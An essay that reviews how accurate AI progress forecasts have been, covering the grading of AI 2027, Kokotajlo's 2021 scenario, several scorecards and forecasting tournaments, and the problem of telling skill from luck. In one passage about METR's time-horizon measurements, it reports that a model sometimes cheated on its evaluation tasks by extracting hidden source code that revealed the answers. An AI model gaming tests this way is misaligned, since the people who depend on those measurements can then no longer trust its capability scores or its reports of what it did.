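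(The first pace is a straight-line estimate. The third follows from a remark of Lifland's that revenue and valuation together averaged 80%.)

SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems for AI to fix. Measured from a starting score of 72%, AI gained only 2.5 of the predicted 13 points. But the result depends on which scores count. Readers of *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) pointed out that Anthropic had reported 80.2% for a model allowed extra computing to work on each problem in parallel. Using that figure raises progress from 0.2 to 0.6 of the predicted pace. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* (2026) analyses a survey whose respondents also overestimated progress, expecting 88% by the end of 2025, when the best score was 81%.

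The time-horizon result has two values because the AI Futures Project had shared a graph that contained an error. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as that graph predicted, but 1.04 times as fast as predicted by a central run of the model behind the scenario. A strict grader would use 0.66 because the public saw the graph, but 1.04 is better evidence about the model. The next grading could have a similar problem. At the scenario's speed, the old model predicts an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026, while the group's newer model predicts about a year. Someone should specify which prediction will be graded before the measurements come in.

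The newsletter Second Thoughts (2026) objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction. It argued that the most important part of the forecast was how much AI speeds up AI research, where the figure was only 17%.

Kokotajlo replied that people could easily misread the 17%. He and his co-authors had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario, partly because of a METR trial in which programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the forecasters had thought that AI made research 10% faster in April 2025 and would make it 22% faster by December, but now think the true figures were 2% and 12%. Measured from the original 10%, the speed-up grew by 2 of the expected 12 points, which is 17% of the predicted pace. Measured from the corrected 2%, it grew by 10 points,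 or 83% of that pace.

So the speed-up may have grown at nearly the expected rate from a lower level. The authors acknowledge that this is still a delay. But nobody can observe the speed-up directly, and estimates of it vary widely. By November 2026, METR's work at Anthropic had put it ahead of the scenario.

### How fifteen results became one

The method of averaging strongly affects the estimated pace. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions concern computing power, so counting every prediction equally gives that category nearly half the weight. This produces a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead combined the results within each category first, which gives 58–66%.

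If the seven compute predictions averaged 0.95, the other eight must have averaged only about 0.58 for the overall mean to be 0.75. The authors had a good reason to give compute less weight, since they were mainly uncertain about how capable an AI a given amount of compute would produce. They also chose the less flattering figure. But they explained the choice in the same post as the results, and a forecaster who preferred 84% could have argued just as plausibly that every prediction should count once.

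In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario again and estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, using 75% as their working figure. The rise from 65% may not all reflect faster progress, because the group had also changed the list of predictions. They had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the bad miss on SWE-bench, and the compute predictions for late 2025. Dropping old predictions is defensible when measuring the current pace, but a grade of the forecasters should include them.

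The biggest miss in August was about public attention to AI, which had not risen at all in the survey the group had chosen. The authors wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before. A reader commented on the update that he trusted the survey more than their impressions, because they mostly hear from people who react to AI news. One author agreed that outsiders who knew nothing else should trust the survey more. He also accepted that public attention doesn't make AI progress faster or slower, so they might have done better to leave it out, which would have raised the measured pace. That argument is sensible, but it would have been more convincing if they had made it before the prediction failed.

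### Turning a pace into a date

The scenario has full automation of coding at about the start of 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. To adjust a date, the authors divide the time from April 2025 by the pace:

new date = 2025.25 + (scenario date − 2025.25) ÷ pace

At 65%, the 1.75 years to the start of 2027 become 2.69 years, which gives December 2027. Other ways of measuring the pace give quite different dates:

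| Pace | Source of the figure | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.58 | Lowest average by category | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 0.65 | Headline figure | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.75 | Mean of single predictions | End of July 2027 | End of November 2028 |
| 0.84 | Median of single predictions | End of April 2027 | July 2028 |
| 1.04 | Time horizon alone | December 2026 | November 2027 |

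The model run used for the time-horizon comparison reaches superhuman coding in March 2027. Using March instead of January as the starting date moves the 65% date to spring 2028.

The calculation assumes that the pace of the first nine months will last. Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted this because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. Their model then gave mid-2028 for coding automation and mid-2030 for superintelligence. The formula also stretches the last part of the story, in which AI improves itself, from 12 months to 18. Results from 2025 provide hardly any evidence about that part, since AI was doing so little of the research that year. Kokotajlo gave the method little weight in August, when he moved his forecast for an Automated Coder one month earlier because of it.

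Forecasters at FutureSearch studied the same models before *AI 2027* came out and expected superhuman coders in 2032, because they thought research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention would slow progress. A year later, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moved the date to 2031. That date requires progress from April 2025 to mid-2031 to average about 31% of the scenario's pace, less than half of what either grading found. FutureSearch could still be right, since the bottlenecks could mostly lie ahead, but progress would have to slow a lot relative to the scenario, and the update expresses doubt that the obstacles will delay development that much.

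### Claims without numbers

Most of *AI 2027* is prose, and Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that most of its claims about 2025 were on schedule. As it predicted, AI agents that could order a meal or book a trip appeared but struggled to find users. They also recorded a clear miss, since *AI 2027* had put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals and the real lead was two months at most.

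Some of the correct claims were too easy to deserve much credit. The scenario describes companies writing documents that set out how their AI should behave, but its authors admit that companies were already doing this when they published it. A tracker from May 2025 reported "100% accuracy" for the scenario, but *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* objected that the claims it had marked correct were obvious, very general or already true.

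Vague claims also tend to get generous readings. The AI Futures Project called AI's ability to help with bioweapons "on track" because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their official risk levels. A reader replied on the project's blog that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the higher level. In its August grading, the group called the prediction that Chinese AI would be about six months behind "basically right". One version of that post puts the gap at four months and another at seven, but both give the same verdict. FutureSearch's update went further, drawing a parallel between the scenario's "AI safety sympathizers", who lose their influence or their jobs in 2027, and the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That was a dispute between a government and a company, and few people would have predicted it from reading the scenario.

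People who grade their own forecasts can forget a miss. A reader noticed that companies were releasing their best models within about a month, while he had understood the scenario to say they would keep them back for much longer. The authors agreed and said they had forgotten to mention it. Outside graders make other mistakes, such as the misreading of the 17%, which Second Thoughts corrected after Kokotajlo and Lifland replied. An outside grade followed by the author's reply is therefore better than either alone.

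Independent graders can disagree, even about the same few months. In July 2025, *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* suggested that progress might be running at half the scenario's speed. That autumn, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) called the predictions for mid-2025 "substantially vindicated" and late by "weeks, not months". The estimate of weeks can't be right for SWE-bench, where the best score was still below the predicted 85% at the end of December.

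The most systematic outside effort is *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), which covers 53 predictions. By April 2026, it had these results:

| Confirmed | Ahead | On track | Behind | Emerging | Not yet testable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 13 | 9 |

The tracker's author adds up the first three columns and gets 27 out of 53, or 51%. Leaving out the nine predictions that nobody can test yet raises this to 61%, and also leaving out the "emerging" ones raises it to 87%. Counting only confirmed predictions lowers it to 26%. The author says that most of the predictions about AI's abilities are running late, but only four predictions are marked "behind", so some of the late ones are probably in the "emerging" column. The author has no connection with the AI Futures Project but uses its grading as a reference point, so the two results are not fully independent.

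### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It describes each year from 2022 to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten called it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Kokotajlo went through it with the journalist Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The table combines their conversation with the grades in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025).

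| Claim in the 2021 essay | Year | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI revenue repays training costs within about a year | 2023 | Right |
| The US and China fight over chip restrictions | 2024 | Right, but it began in 2022 |
| The largest training run takes about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | 2024 | Close |
| No models substantially bigger than the year before | 2024 | Graders disagree |
| New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | Wrong |
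| Hype fades as chatbots stop gaining users quickly | 2024 | Wrong |
| AI propaganda splits the internet into separate camps | 2024–2026 | Mostly wrong |
| Progress comes from letting models work longer before answering | 2025 | Right |
| Agents learn by playing games such as Diplomacy | 2025 | Agents came, but by another route |
| Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | 2026 | Too low |
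| The age of the AI assistant arrives | 2026 | Right |

The essay's best predictions were about how the technology would develop. Kokotajlo expected models to write "notes to self" and to work together in "bureaucracies", and both ideas closely match what reasoning models and teams of agents now do. His worst predictions were about factories and politics. He expected AI-driven persuasion and censorship to push liberals and conservatives onto separate technology, and told Collier that he had basically got this wrong. He added that the effect of bots on public opinion is hard to measure and might be larger than it looks.

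The outside evaluation found 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 and graded them one by one:

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

The original adds up two of the columns wrongly, giving totals of 8 and 6. Accuracy was lower for predictions further ahead, as one would expect. The grader spent only about an hour on the claims, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several grades after showing them to Kokotajlo's colleague Lifland. Even so, getting more than half of such specific claims right is impressive for a text that its author offered as one plausible story.

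The claim about model size shows that a prediction's grade can depend heavily on the grader. The evaluation lists "We don't see anything substantially bigger" among the essay's most impressive predictions. Collier told Kokotajlo that companies did train some bigger models in 2024, and Kokotajlo agreed that the prediction was a miss.

To allow for difficulty, the evaluation multiplied each prediction's correctness score, from 0 to 2, by a difficulty score from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). The essay averaged 3.37. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov scored 2.50 in an earlier study that used the same rule, but he was predicting 36 years ahead on average. The rule corrects for easy claims but rewards wild ones too much. A claim of difficulty 5 with a 30% chance of being right earns 3 points on average, whereas a claim of difficulty 1 that is certain to be right earns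 2. The grader also judged difficulty in 2025, when some of the claims must have looked more obvious than they had in 2021.

o3-mini, an AI model, also graded the evaluation's claims for 2022 and 2023. Its correctness grades differed from the human's by an average of 0.75 points on a scale spanning 2 points, and it graded a claim about 2030 as if that year had already passed. The model is now old and had no web access, so current models should do better.

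### Other scorecards and their rules

The State of AI Report (2026) grades its own predictions by stricter rules than most self-graders use. Each prediction needs an event, a threshold and a deadline. The report never edits the wording afterwards, and it gives a reason for each verdict. Its accuracy depends heavily on the subject. For predictions made up to 2024, counting a partial hit as half, it scored 75% on what companies would do and 38% each on investment and geopolitics.

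Graders have the most room to be generous with partial hits, which made up five of the ten verdicts on the 2025 predictions. The other five were two hits and three misses, so the score for that year was 20% if partial hits count as zero and 45% if they get half credit.

The authors say they more often got the timing wrong than the direction. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. A pace multiplier would score that prediction at about 0.25, because it took four years instead of one. The pace rule is better for judging whether the forecaster understood where things were heading, but the deadline rule is more useful to someone who had to act within the year.

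Several people have graded Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. In June 2025, Delisle (2025) checked its figures for computing power, investment and revenue against public data and found they mostly held up. In March 2026, Harris (2026), in *How did Leo do?*, had Claude grade the essay and Gemini look for errors. The clearest miss in that evaluation was AI revenue. Aschenbrenner had predicted an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the highest estimate was $60 billion.

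That grade came about three months before the deadline. Aschenbrenner expected revenue to double every six months, and at that rate $60 billion in late March becomes $100 billion in mid-August, six or seven weeks late. Over the two years since the essay, that would be about 0.94 times the pace he predicted. If growth stays on course, a 40% shortfall and a seven-week delay describe the same gap, though the shortfall sounds much worse. Harris softened the wording after a reader objected.

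Another reader keeps a live scorecard of the essay, with three predictions on track, one wrong and two still open. The one marked wrong is a different prediction, that openly available models would fall behind, but they are only about three to six months behind the best. The reader says in advance that a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models would reopen that verdict. Few other graders say what would change their verdicts. Readers also complained that Harris's evaluation had neglected the arms race between the US and China, which is central to the essay, and Harris then added a section on it. A complete list of the essay's claims at the start would have prevented the omission.

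Marcus counted sixteen out of seventeen predictions as correct, which gives him the best hit rate of all, at 94%. The list he graded is *25 AI Predictions for 2025* (Marcus, 2025). At least nine of his high-confidence predictions were that something would "continue", including hallucinations, reasoning errors, copyright lawsuits and weak American regulation. Someone who predicted no change would have got nearly all of those right. Several have no threshold, so it is hard to imagine what would have counted as a miss. For example, he doesn't specify how unreliable AI has to be for unreliability to "haunt" it.

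Even Marcus's correct prediction that AGI would not arrive in 2025 separates him from very few people. One is Elon Musk, who had guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of that year. But if Marcus had given "no AGI in 2025" a probability of 99% and a typical forecaster had given it 97%, the likelihood ratio between them would be only 1.02. Marcus also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. A reader of his blog restated this as an optimist's prediction that one system could solve up to four, which shows how little it rules out.

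| Scorecard | Grader | Claims | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marcus, 2025 | Himself | 17 | 94% right |
| "What 2026 Looks Like", 2022–2024 | Outsider | 35 | 54% right |
| *AI 2027 Tracker* | Outsider | 53 | 51% confirmed, ahead or on track |
| State of AI Report | Its authors | 69 | 48% right |
| *AI 2027*, numbers for 2025 | Its authors | 15 | 65% of the predicted pace |

This table is not a reliable ranking, because easy claims can inflate a score. A list of fifteen claims that each have a 98% chance of coming true and five that each have a 30% chance will score 81% on average, and almost all of that comes from the first fifteen. A grader can correct for this by removing every claim that the baseline also got right. That would remove most of Marcus's list but leave much of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, because few simple rules would have predicted in 2021 that models would improve by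 thinking for longer.

### What benchmarks can say about AGI

A forecaster can be right about every benchmark up to 2026 and still be wrong about AGI, so early success isn't necessarily much evidence for the later predictions. Alexander, who wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and colleagues, made this point on his blog in October 2025. He wrote that the early predictions in *AI 2027* were mostly extrapolations of benchmark trends, whereas the later ones depend on a more controversial theory about AI improving itself.

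Kokotajlo compares his two scenarios by counting changes in the technology. His 2021 essay correctly predicted several, from models that predict text to chatbots, and then to reasoning and agents. *AI 2027* covers a shorter period but more changes, including entirely new designs and AI that learns continuously, so he expects it to be harder to get right.

Second Thoughts argues that people who expect an explosion in AI abilities and people who expect slower, messier progress make similar predictions about the period before very advanced AI arrives. If so, early results would do little to show which group is right. Lifland disagreed. He expected plenty of evidence before then, though he thought it would need careful interpretation and might not change many minds.

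The measures that best separate the two views are among the hardest to grade. Both sides could have expected rising scores on SWE-bench and more data centres. They disagree about whether better coding will lead to much faster research, and whether faster research will lead to AI that is better than people at everything else. The speed-up of AI research is direct evidence on the first question, but estimates of it come mostly from surveys and educated guesses. A good trial of how much faster researchers work with AI would be better evidence about the rest of the *AI 2027* schedule than another ten benchmark results.

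## Comparing forecasters on the same questions

Some lists of predictions are much easier than others, so a fair comparison requires everyone to answer the same questions, worded the same way, at the same time.

Differences in question difficulty can distort comparisons between subjects. On yes-or-no questions, the Metaculus community beat a simple formula by 1.25 points overall but by only 0.88 points when the subject was AI, according to Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*. AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects, Metaculus may have asked harder questions about it, or its users may have known less about it. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

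The wording of a question can affect the forecast more than the choice of forecaster does. In 2016, Katja Grace surveyed 352 AI researchers and asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2061. She also asked when machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply, and the median answer was 2138.

A fair comparison also accounts for when people answered. At the turn of 2025, AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI progress, ran a survey in which 421 people forecast the coming year. While it was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3, which raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it. The early respondents had less information, so their larger error doesn't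 necessarily mean they were worse forecasters. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Kokotajlo came 41st of 413 on the full leaderboard but 8th of the 138 who answered before o3, which is the fairer ranking for him.

### Experts and superforecasters

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the same questions to 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and others experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. Of the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, four gave especially clear results about AI. The table gives the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome, and adds the ratio between them.

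| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

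The experts did better on all four, although they too thought each outcome less likely than not. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be strong evidence for the experts if the questions were independent. But all four outcomes depended on rapid improvement in language models, so anyone who underestimated it was likely to miss all four. The combined ratio is probably much closer to 3, roughly the ratio from a single question, than to 65.

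Over all 38 questions, the experts had no clear advantage, partly because they expected more progress than the superforecasters did on both AI and climate, which helped them on AI but hurt them on climate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the climate questions, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

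Forecasters in an earlier contest also underestimated AI progress. In mid-2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, had professional forecasters predict the best scores on MATH and MMLU. They expected about 13% on MATH a year later, but the best model reached about 50%. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters on the site Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low. However, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. Because the two accounts disagree about which group did worse, the contest is weak evidence about which to trust, though the forecasts were too low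 in both.

More recent surveys don't produce a stable ranking either. In late 2025, the LEAP panel's experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they differed the experts tended to expect more progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But when the panel forecast the following spring the year in which an AI would have an eight-hour time horizon at an 80% success rate, the superforecasters' median was 2028, the experts' was 2030 and the public's was 2037.

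Todd gives a fuller ranking for the 18 months to October 2026. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Things the leaders expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. That is useful to know when reading company announcements, but the ranking doesn't compare the groups on equal terms, because leaders choose what to predict while panel members have to answer the questions they are given.

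### Simple rules and crowds

Participants in the 2022 tournament were far more accurate than educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of participants. Yet individual superforecasters and experts did not beat two simple rules, "nothing changes" and "the trend continues". The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

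Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. If accuracy follows a bell curve, that is the difference between the 50th and the 84th percentile. The median forecast may have been slightly better than predicting no change, but it didn't beat predicting that the trend would continue.

A median helps because people's individual errors partly cancel. Suppose five people forecast a score that turns out to be 50, and they say 20, 35, 45, 70 and 90. They are off by 22 points on average, but their median is off by only 5. If all five forecasts had been 30 points lower for some shared reason, the median would have been 15, an error of 35 points. The error in the olympiad gold forecasts was shared, so averaging 2.3% and 8.6% would not have warned anybody that a gold was coming.

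Forecasters who do extrapolate may still pick too slow a trend, as happened in LEAP's survey of April and May 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's forecast and 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months left in the year.

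The experts' forecast implies a doubling time of 7.1 months, because going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes log₂(3.4/1.5), or 1.18, doublings, and 8.4 months were left in the year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues had just adopted a doubling time of about four months, which would have given 6.4 hours by the end of December. The experts' longer-range forecast was even slower. With a doubling every 7.1 months, the time horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but their median for that milestone was 2030.

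In fairness to the panel, part of the jump came from the timing of METR's publication. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testing a model usually takes at least one to two weeks, so Mythos Preview could probably already do these tasks when many panelists answered, and they were partly forecasting the measurement of an existing model.

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. If that length is for a 50% success rate, the length at 80% would be considerably shorter, so AI may not have passed the panel's eight-hour milestone.

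The measurements are also becoming less reliable, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) point out in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, and the model's time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. In May, METR considered any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the answer. Its 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Two forecasters who agreed completely about AI could therefore give answers more than 20 times apart if the question didn't say how to treat cheating.

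### The same questions six years apart

In 2016 and 2022, Grace's group, AI Impacts, asked AI researchers identically worded questions about 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Alexander checked the answers in 2023 and found that the 2016 researchers had done remarkably well. Six milestones had arrived before the median dates they had given, and six had arrived late or were still overdue. Only one result fell outside their 90% range. They had been almost sure that AI would beat the best people at the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't.

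The 2022 researchers had six more years of information but did much worse. Nine milestones had come earlier than their median dates. None could have come later yet, because all the median dates were still in the future. But the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving by the time they did. Well-calibrated forecasters should expect only about three of 32 milestones ever to arrive that early, but for this group eight did so within a year.

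Some of the mistakes were about milestones that AI had already reached. The 2022 median forecast for an AI that could win the World Series of Poker was 2027, although the judges agreed that an AI called Pluribus had reached that level in 2019. ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey closed, met five more milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

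Alexander suspects that many researchers judged how hard a task sounded and translated that into a respectable number of years, such as five to ten for a task of medium difficulty, rather than forecasting a date. If so, their dates should move later as time passes, and between 2016 and 2022 the date for the median milestone did, by three years. In 2016, "five to ten years" happened to be about right for many tasks. In 2022 it was too long for several of them, which AI was about to do.

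### Which kinds of progress people misjudged

Forecasters have most often underestimated AI progress in mathematics and, recently, AI revenue. They have tended to overestimate public concern about AI, and in one tournament they also overestimated growth in computing power. Their record on other benchmarks is mixed. AI Digest's survey for 2025 covers several of these subjects, and many respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

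| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% ranges containing the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
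| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73% |

(The values for RE-Bench, SWE-bench and FrontierMath are those after o3.)

Overall, 77% of the 906 ranges contained the result, close to the 80% that good calibration requires. But there were only seven outcomes, so a slightly different year could have changed that figure a lot.

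On Cybench, some respondents expected companies not to publish high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. The OSWorld result is harder to interpret because its organisers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so respondents forecast scores on a different version of the test from the one used to evaluate the models.

The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half, partly because the survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, which was out of date. By the end of that year, combined revenue was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent in effect expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, and applying that growth to the newer figure gives $21.8 billion. The old figure therefore accounts for about 40% of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold rather than 3.4-fold.

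Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk levels. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% each time.

In mathematics, the long-range forecasts were the least accurate. The 2016 researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top journals in 2066, and the 2022 researchers expected it in 2037, but AI did it in 2026. However, the 2016 researchers had expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, and it still couldn't in 2023.

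On the Metaculus questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned, by contrast, forecasters slightly overestimated economic indicators, though *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* notes that this result could be chance. Those questions had resolved by June 2023, before AI revenue rose sharply. A forecaster who lowered their economic forecasts in response would have done badly in 2025.

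Experts also seem to have greatly underestimated progress on hard programming problems. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert expected the best model to score 14% on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The gain was smaller than the percentages suggest, because the set had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader of the institute's newsletter pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each but three between them, so GPT-5.2 added two to the total. Even so, it reached 33% about five years earlier than the experts had forecast.

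AI has progressed more slowly on practical tasks than on mathematics. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, reviews ten forecasts that its author made in January about what AI would do by the end of the year. The author gave five tasks about an 80% chance and five harder ones about a 20% chance. By 13 August, AI had solved the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad and finished a Pokémon game. It had arguably also produced mathematics fit for a top journal, though perhaps not a readable paper, and had probably made a simple visual novel. It was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

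The author estimates that AI was completing tasks 30–50% faster than expected, but the count of successes doesn't support this. The forecast probabilities add up to five expected successes by the end of December. At a steady rate, about three would have come by mid-August, and the actual number was between two and four, depending on how strictly one judges. The case for faster progress rests mainly on mathematics, where AI had arguably achieved even the task given a 20% chance, months before the deadline.

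### Whether people with short timelines were more accurate

AI Digest's survey provides the most direct test. It asked respondents when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Those who expected this by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but their forecasts were no more accurate on the five benchmarks. Their mean accuracy score was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for those who expected it later. Higher accuracy scores are better, and individual ones ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally skilled, a gap at least that large would arise by chance 39% of the time.

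This test covers a narrow range of opinion. Half of the respondents expected such machines by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so it mostly compares people who expected them very soon with people who expected them fairly soon. It provides little evidence about someone who expects AGI in 2070. It also leaves out revenue, where a bold forecast would have helped a forecaster's score most.

Some people with short timelines did very well. Besides Kokotajlo, two of his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, Jonas Vollmer and Thomas Larsen, came 10th and 16th of 413. They did especially well on Cybench, where progress was quick, and on public concern about AI, which grew less than most respondents expected, so expecting everything to go fast doesn't fully explain their scores. Vollmer's worst result was on SWE-bench, and Kokotajlo's and Larsen's were on RE-Bench, in each case because they expected too much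 progress. These results cover only the staff members who took part and agreed to be named.

Respondents' accuracy on benchmarks doesn't show which of their dates for human-level AI is right, because those with later dates were just as accurate. The AI Futures Project notes that respondents were about right on benchmarks and that their median date for human-level AI was 2030, which would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for 2030. The same reasoning would also put AI on track for the later dates. People can agree on next year's scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades. A crucial disagreement between them is about how well benchmarks measure progress towards AGI.

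The olympiad provides a smaller test. In early 2022, two AI safety researchers gave odds on AI winning gold by 2025. Paul Christiano, who expected AI to advance fairly smoothly, said 8%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected more sudden jumps, said at least 16%. Neither thought it likely, but Yudkowsky gave the actual outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano did, which counts slightly in his favour.

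The 2022 tournament's organisers also compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their views on existential risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Views on existential risk aren't the same as forecasts of when AGI will arrive, since a person can expect AGI soon and think it safe.

The correlation may be missing partly because the two sides disagreed too little about the near future. Karger and colleagues found that participants who were strongly worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. If worried and unworried people gave similar answers about 2024, events that year could not have shown which side was right. The participants also spent four months discussing their forecasts, with rewards for sharing their best arguments, but neither side changed the other's mind much.

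AI Digest's survey for 2026 may be a better test because it also covers how much AI speeds up people's work. People with short and long timelines should disagree more about that than about benchmark scores. The survey closed to new forecasts on 25 January, and the final results won't be available until the year ends.

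## Telling skill from luck among early correct predictors

On the podcast Freakonomics, the economist Steven Levitt describes his mother, a self-proclaimed psychic who predicted a stock market crash every year. She was right twice in 15 years and talked a lot about those two predictions, but Levitt had to remind her of the other 13. He points out that a person whose wild prediction came true has every reason to keep mentioning it, while hardly anyone gains from listing the 118 predictions that failed.

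If AGI arrives in 2027, people who predicted that year will be more likely to bring up their forecasts than people who predicted 2025. Luck alone can produce an impressive record when enough people make predictions. If 1,000 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, about one of them will get all ten right.

A crowded field also favours people who take risks. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a model by the organisation theorist James March in which many firms compete for the best result. As the number of competitors grows, the winner is increasingly likely to be the firm whose results vary most, even if its average is poor. Similarly, someone who mainly wants to be remembered for correctly predicting when AGI would arrive should pick a date that few others have picked.

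### Why a bold success can be a bad sign

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), the management scholars Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued that correctly predicting an extreme event may be evidence of poor judgement.

They start from the fact that evidence about the future is noisy and extreme outcomes are rare. A careful forecaster who sees striking evidence therefore moves only part of the way from what usually happens towards what the evidence suggests, and seldom predicts anything extreme. A forecaster who overreacts takes the evidence at face value and often predicts extremes. Most of those predictions are wrong, but he still makes more correct ones than the careful forecaster does.

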